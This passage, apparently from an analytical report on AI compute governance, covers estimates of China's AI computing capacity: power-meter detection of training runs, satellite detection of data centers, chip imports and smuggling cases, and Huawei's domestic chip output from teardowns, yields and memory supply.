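Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter measuring a whole facility's power could detect this rhythm. They simulated a data center in which one job had 90% of the peak AI power, with several small training jobs in the background. The main job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. A simulated meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

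The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so looking for one fixed frequency often fails. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They divided each recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measured the strength of each frequency in every slice. A path picks one frequency per slice, and its score is:

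score = (sum of L over all slices − number of frequency steps) / number of slices

L is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency divided by the median strength in that slice. A frequency step is 0.0625 cycles per second, and the subtraction penalizes paths that jump between frequencies. A computer finds the highest-scoring path, and the detector reports training if the score exceeds a threshold. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

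Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a main training run would cause a false alarm. The detector found at least 96% of the training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% with no drift but only 59% with a little. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

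A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at a site where no training takes place. For longer monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many periods and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long run. They tested eight ways an operator might disguise training, and only one hid much of it. The strongest version of that disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In an experiment with a very small language model, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

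All the power recordings in the study were simulated. The training simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference simulation themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility. Inference run in large scheduled batches could also have a regular rhythm and cause false alarms. The evidence for the signal is better close to the chips. In an earlier experiment cited in the study, measurements from a probe on a processor's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

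### What a distant observer can learn

The method assumes that the verifier owns a tamper-evident meter at the site, which inspectors could install under an agreement. Without access, a foreign government can't get the same readings from satellite images, because satellites pass over too rarely to record a cycle that lasts a second. Electricity statistics and ordinary bills can't replace the meter either, because they cover far longer periods, and averaging over even one second removes most of the signal.

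An intelligence service might obtain readings from equipment that supplies the site, but it would have to know that they were genuine and recorded often enough. Some operators even out the load between the chips and the meter to protect the grid, so the service would also need to know whether this site did so. Hourly consumption data could still show when a new building started running and roughly how busy it was, but not whether it was training a model.

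DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. They would occupy only part of the site, which DeepSeek hopes will reach gigawatt scale, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Xataka places DeepSeek's planned gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab.

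Epoch AI's figures imply that each 950DT counts for about half an H100, so the 160,000 chips would amount to about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Huawei has running at Horinger. In 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, close to the estimate for training Grok 4. If the reported plan is right, DeepSeek won't use these chips for a training run on that scale, although it could change its mind later. An observer who knew only the size of the site might still conclude that DeepSeek was preparing one.

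With no information about a particular site, an analyst can start from national averages. 郭 puts training at 25% of China's AI computing capacity. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development expects inference to reach 85% by 2030, as 刘 (2026) reports in *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity*. The analyst might therefore assume that a quarter of the site's chips are for training, but a single site could be used entirely for training or entirely for inference.

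### The smallest site a satellite search would find

An observer also has to consider unannounced sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones, mainly because those use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| Compute | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Buildings with similar equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power |
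|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly very large commercial buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100e could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of large towers beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container.

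The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. Other buildings with large, steady loads would complicate a search of electricity records. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock. The search would also need help from the electricity company.

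The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single open analysis, an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest of them 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could therefore be well below 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies with sharper images may be able to spot even smaller sites.

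Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a large country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false positives to check. This may be why Epoch AI, which relies on leads to find sites, expects to miss sites several times larger than Koopmanschap and Barten's limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100e, which would give a 10-megawatt site about 10,000 H100e. The site would have only about 4,800 with the chips that Epoch AI assumes at Horinger, or 1,900 with those it assumes at Zhangbei. Even with 10,000 H100e running at a third of their peak speed, training Grok 4 would take about two years and five months. One site of this size is therefore a minor concern for an estimate of frontier training today. It would matter more if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute,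 or to spread a training run efficiently over many small sites.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

Chip production gives a rough upper limit on hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that companies worldwide own 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner.

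This limit is very loose, because a cluster of a million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, and satellites would probably reveal it long before it reached that size. The limit also excludes chips that belong to a known company but are in an unknown place. Most of Huawei's 910C chips, for example, are outside Horinger, and knowing who bought them would not rule out a secret site if the buyer was cooperating with the government.

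Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the upper end would be difficult. They note that nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

Exotic ways to hide a data center, such as building it under the sea, are not necessarily the most likely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that an underwater site for training a frontier model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's best-known underwater data center used 240 kilowatts, and the company ended the project in 2024.

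Power and cooling would be manageable underwater, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can replace a faulty cable quickly, but current underwater designs have to be lifted out of the water for repairs.

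An underwater site would be hard to find once it was running. Building and maintaining it would be much more visible, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider such a site possible but unlikely.

They think underground sites are more practical because technicians can reach the equipment. Disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Both may be easier to detect in operation than an underwater site, but their construction is less conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using seismic sensors to detect underground sites, since the sensors can pick up vibrations from machinery. They have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search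 a whole country.

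## Counting imported and smuggled chips

A data center that satellites can't find still needs chips, so an analyst can also estimate a country's compute by counting the chips it has obtained. For China, the count starts with imports. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

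Analysts can track lawful imports through company accounts and export licenses. Smuggled chips usually leave no public record until an investigator or journalist finds some of them, so any total has to include a guess at how many have not been found.

### Lawful imports

Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, modified versions of its A100 and H100 that fell just below the limits. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20. The values in the table are approximate and come from each chip's rated 8-bit speed.

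| Chip | H100e per chip | Position under American and Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 0.3 | Washington barred new sales in late 2023 |
| H800 | 1 | Washington barred new sales in late 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | Washington required a license from April 2025 and relented in July; Beijing then restricted imports |
| H200 | 1 | Washington has considered licenses case by case since January 2026; Beijing withholds approval for large-scale imports |
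| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Over 2 | Washington has never authorized sales |

The H800 counts as a full H100e because Nvidia slowed its connections to other chips but not its arithmetic. The H20 counts for less because its arithmetic is much slower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, or about 220,000 H100e. That would be roughly 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each.

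A raw chip count can mislead because chips differ in computing power. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Most were probably H20s, since American rules had barred new H800 sales by then, and a million H20s are equivalent to only about 150,000 H100s.

Company accounts show revenue, but not always where the chips went. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Nvidia booked $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though many of those chips would have gone to data centers in other countries. Customs data are limited too, because they tend to group AI servers with other computers and rely on a declared destination, which a smuggler can falsify.

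The H200 count depends on which stage of the trade the analyst measures. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports licensing data that a congressional committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, all of them H200s or a comparable AMD chip. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added about 40% to the 2.2 million H100e implied by China's official total for June 2026.

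Most of the AI chips the US had approved for China had not arrived. Entries in the released data are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Beijing then became the main obstacle. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

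Nvidia's accounts suggest a much smaller number of completed sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. An order in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) works out at about $243,000 per H200 server, or $30,000 per chip if each server holds the usual eight. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than reported.

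Financial Express also reports that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which fits the lower figure. Tens of thousands had probably entered the mainland lawfully.

Nvidia's forecasts would not have helped predict even its own sales in China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that the company was forecasting no data-center revenue from China. Nvidia was then about a month into the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion there.

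On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. American rules still allow licensed H200 sales of up to half the quantity shipped to US customers. But because Nvidia is not shipping and Beijing is not approving large imports, lawful sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China seem to have nearly stopped at the end of 2026.

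### Diversion and the Super Micro case

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. One estimate uses evidence of chips being diverted from lawful supply chains outside China, mostly from indictments and reports of missing chips. The other uses evidence of smuggled chips being resold in China. The two estimates should roughly agree because nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

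For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of this compute, and the largest of the other ten involves about 10,000 chips.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* identifies them as the co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors say the servers went to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia that couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on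 to China. When a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, Sun allegedly helped stage dummies in their place. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, the indictment also alleges that participants used a hair dryer when attaching serial numbers to the dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating with the investigation. After an independent review, it said its current senior management had not known about the alleged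 scheme.

The $2.5 billion is what prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company received. In the indictment, they identify only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the orders ended up there. Epoch AI therefore allows for between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth having reached China.

### Megaspeed

The public evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Epoch AI relies on press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but some could have been in storage or at places Nvidia didn't check. Epoch AI's model lets the number that reached China vary from zero to 50,000. It also assumes that about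 80% of the missing chips were Blackwells, which makes all 50,000 equivalent to 111,000 H100e. If they were all H100s or H200s, they would be equivalent to only 50,000 H100e.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but that the two departments announced no charges in their statement on it. In late November 2026, Commerce placed Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that Alibaba says Apex never diverted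 chips in violation of American restrictions.

According to The Straits Times, Reuters has since reviewed internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025 that contain 110 entries worth $13.3 billion. This total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it isn't the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex had a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules. If these are the same machines, the total counts them once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it rented them out.

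The records don't show any hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used all the equipment. Chinese firms could generally rent chips in Southeast Asia legally at the time, so large orders on behalf of Alibaba are not by themselves evidence of smuggling. Those orders could also explain Megaspeed's large purchases without any smuggling.

### Resale

Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted, so dealers advertise them and journalists can count the dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and had direct contact with 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

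The resale side of the model multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one moves, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without using a visible seller:

smuggled chips per year = sellers × chips per seller / share passing through visible sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with 204 to 12,000 chips each and a visible share of about 82%. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each. That makes 120,000 chips, or 146,000 after dividing by the visible share. The full model, which also uses diversion evidence, gives 169,000 chips.

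The volume per seller is the least certain input, since the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. A few large dealers can also outweigh dozens of small ones. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips during the American H20 ban between April and July 2025, out of more than $1 billion for the whole market.

Counting dealers can also overstate China's supply. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting, describes a trader in Shenzhen who phoned his suppliers before quoting a price, so several such traders could be offering the same servers. Another trader said he had been selling Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians for four or five years, so some chips that reach the Chinese market don't stay in China.

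### The combined estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from two estimates, one based on diversion and one on resale, and gives the diversion estimate more weight. The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, while the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, despite the weighting, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging draws from them raises the median.

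If the median is right, smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's AI compute. At the top of the interval it would have supplied more than half.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because an error on one side can partly offset an error on the other. This works less well if both sides share errors. For example, some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may also be in the Super Micro indictment, and Epoch AI can't tell how many. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. That seems slightly overconfident, since its own interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

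### The detection rate

Most of the uncertainty about how many chips were diverted comes from not knowing what share investigators and journalists have detected. In a simplified version of the calculation, the midpoints of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed are about 106,000 and 55,000 H100e, and the ten smaller cases add about 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that such reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to roughly 150,000. This estimates the known diversion that reached China, and courts have confirmed only a small part of it.

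total smuggled = known diversion that reached China / detection rate

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 80% | 188,000 H100e |

The same evidence gives totals that differ by a factor of eight. These totals span almost exactly the interval from Epoch AI's diversion model, so learning more about the known cases would do little to narrow that interval. Epoch AI's main text gives the detection rate a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although one of its notes puts the upper bound at 60%.

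Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, because the number of undetected cases is unknown. Epoch AI instead draws on estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these more comparable than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments that got through.

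The comparison is plausible but loose. Tax agencies can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they normally miss, but nobody has published a comparable audit of exported chips. Detection also depends on how hard authorities look. The Justice and Commerce departments have recently stepped up their efforts, with 17 defendants charged in six investigations.

Using a single detection rate for all cases is a further simplification, because investigators are probably more likely to notice a billion-dollar scheme than a few boxes of servers. If they detected 80% of diversion on the scale of Super Micro and Megaspeed but only 10% of the rest, the total in the simplified calculation would be about 400,000 H100e. Smaller schemes would account for 240,000 of that, even though they make up less than a sixth of the known diversion.

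### Other estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the China-focused publication ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians in H100e with 90% intervals.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
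|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), using CNAS for 2024 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

The intervals overlap a great deal, but this only weakly supports the estimates because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI took the resale method and many of its ranges from CNAS, and Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria all gave feedback on its work. All three estimates depend on what the same few journalists learned about the Chinese market. If those journalists misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

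Much of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch AI's median is 23% higher than the earlier estimates in number of chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024, and about as many Blackwells as older chips in 2025.

### Measuring detection directly

Researchers could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate. Suppose they found 400 smuggled servers in China without using information from existing cases, then discovered that investigators' files already contained 100 of the serial numbers. That would imply a detection rate of 25%. If the 400 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, far narrower than a range of 10% to 80%.

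Journalists have shown that the first half is possible. For *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues reviewed hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank listing servers that companies had pledged as collateral for loans. The filings don't name Nvidia, but they give serial numbers, which the reporters compared with records on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. They identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies with ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and her family. Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwells.

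Super Micro told the reporters that it did not do business with these companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. Huang could not be reached for comment. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 3,200, equal to just over 1% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases. They come from one family's network, so they aren't a random sample. They also don't show that Megaspeed diverted chips, since its largest recorded server orders went to a different supplier, Aivres.

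Inspectors could also visit a random sample of the servers exported to high-risk countries and calculate what share is missing. This would not require a detection rate, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that inspectors would have to turn the machines on and read their identities electronically. Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. Zhao and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to require overseas buyers to use such tracking software, which was previously optional. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, Nvidia has opposed a law that would require location checks. Such software would be less useful for chips already in China or in servers that buyers keep disconnected.

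### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the cases made public since then don't provide a new total. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Only 74 of the servers allegedly reached China, because Taiwan's coast guard seized the other 56 in May, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Counting all 130 would overstate the diversion by about three-quarters. Nvidia says it found no indication that its employee knew of the scheme.

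In November the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to make smuggling through them harder. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia had also stopped its manufacturing partners from sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, possibly only temporarily.

Prices in Shenzhen suggest that dealers already expected shortages. An eight-chip B300 server cost at least $3 million there, up from $2 million two months earlier, according to The Insider. That was at least five times the price of a similar server in the United States, which would cost about $500,000 to $600,000. Epoch AI had found that smuggled chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in the cases it studied. The jump may mean fewer chips were getting through, but rising demand or dealers holding back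 stock could also have raised the price.

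## Estimating domestic chip output from teardowns, yields and memory supply

Chinese companies also design AI chips, so imports and smuggling provide only part of China's supply. According to data from the market research firm IDC, cited in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, Chinese companies designed 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. Huawei accounted for about half of these, with 812,000 chips sold under its Ascend brand.

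Export licenses and customs records don't cover chips that Huawei assembles and sells in China. An analyst can instead estimate how many Huawei could have made by checking which parts each chip contains and how many of those parts were available. Many of the parts came from foreign companies, so Huawei's output has depended on past purchases as well as on Chinese factories.

### Taking a chip apart

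In a teardown, a laboratory opens a chip's package and measures the dies, the pieces of processed silicon inside. It uses an electron microscope to examine the size and spacing of the transistors, which identify the manufacturing process and often the company that used it. Markings on the memory can identify its maker and generation, which help to date it.

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian semiconductor research firm, completed its first analyses of Huawei's Ascend 910C in August 2025, a year after taking apart the older 910B. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm concluded Taiwan's TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's processors, had made the 910C's dies. The 910C also contained high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with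 tech from Samsung, TSMC'* identifies it as HBM2E, an older generation, from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, stated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, made the 910C's dies. The teardown contradicts this for the chips TechInsights opened, but other batches may differ. Even if 45% of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, five chips picked at random would all contain TSMC dies about one time in twenty.

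Teardowns can also document Chinese progress. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* cites an analysis of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which confirmed that SMIC had a newer process called N+3. Huawei's current AI chips, the Ascend 950 series, use the same process, so an outsider can learn something about how SMIC makes them by analyzing the phone processor.

### From wafers to finished chips

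Factories make dies on round silicon wafers 300 millimeters across, test them, cut them out and assemble the good ones into packages. The calculation follows the same steps:

finished chips = wafers started × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / dies per chip

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. A simple model of die yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

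Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimeters, and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. A die has A × D defects on average, and the formula gives the probability that it has none.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so analysts have to assume one. Epoch AI gives an example using the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor. If 70% of these dies work, the formula implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. A good, mature process might have about 0.1.

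The table applies both densities to the dies in Huawei's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each and the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. The output figures assume a packaging yield of 75%, which TrendForce attributes to industry sources cited by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
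|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Die yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | 51% | 67% |
| Die yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Finished chips from 10,000 wafers at 0.1 | 154,000 | 360,000 |
| Finished chips from 10,000 wafers at 0.26 | 53,000 | 190,000 |

A higher defect density reduces the yield of large dies much more than that of small ones. Moving from the lower density to the higher one cuts output of the 910C by about two-thirds, but output of the 950 by less than half. At the higher density, a wafer provides about 3.6 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, as it came to rely on SMIC instead of TSMC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also says Chinese companies can reach reasonable yields by combining smaller dies with advanced packaging.

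The formula probably underestimates the yield of usable large dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and a designer can often switch off a faulty section and sell the chip as a slower version.

### SMIC's capacity

Estimates of how many advanced wafers SMIC can process differ by about a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase over two years, to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

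SMIC probably has enough capacity for Huawei's present output under either estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 0.26 defects per square centimeter, these would take about 4,700 wafers a month, or 10% of the higher capacity figure and 24% of the lower one. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, they would take about 12,300 wafers a month, or 27% of the higher figure and 61% of the lower one. SMIC's capacity could limit Huawei if yields are very poor and other customers need most of the wafers.

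Patel and colleagues also conclude that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but they presumably mean millions a year, because that many wafers have room for only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every one works.

According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months from wafer start to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after April would not add to Huawei's output until the following year.

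### The dies from TSMC

Huawei had a large stock of dies from TSMC, so it didn't have to wait for SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies, in violation of export controls. TrendForce reports that CSIS puts the number at over 2 million, enough for 1 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers in 2024 through an intermediary.

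The larger stock could account for nearly everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips would contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. With a packaging yield of 75%, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies.

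The shipments alone don't prove that SMIC made any of the dies. Patel and colleagues believe that it made some. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), suggests that SMIC may have made few or none. McGuire's evidence is that Huawei planned a less powerful chip for 2026 than the one it was already selling. The TechInsights samples fit this view, but Huawei could also have chosen the weaker chip to get better yields.

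### How memory sets the limit

Each processor also needs memory. A 910C has 128 gigabytes, and the stacks that Huawei stockpiled hold 16 gigabytes each, so every chip takes eight stacks. If a failed package also wastes its memory, then:

chips that memory allows = HBM stacks × packaging yield / stacks per chip

The US announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung exported 7 million stacks to China between those dates. With a packaging yield of 70%, those stacks would be enough for about 610,000 Huawei 910Cs. They estimate China's total stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if no packages fail, or about 1.1 million at a 70% yield.

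Domestic supply was much smaller. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That would be enough for at most 250,000 910Cs, or 175,000 at a 70% packaging yield. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs therefore seems to leave out packaging losses, and its upper end would require more than 2 million stacks.

The results of 610,000 and 250,000 differ so much because one starts from a month of Samsung's exports and the other from a forecast of a year's production in China. Treating them as competing estimates of Huawei's annual output would mean comparing a stockpile with a rate of production.

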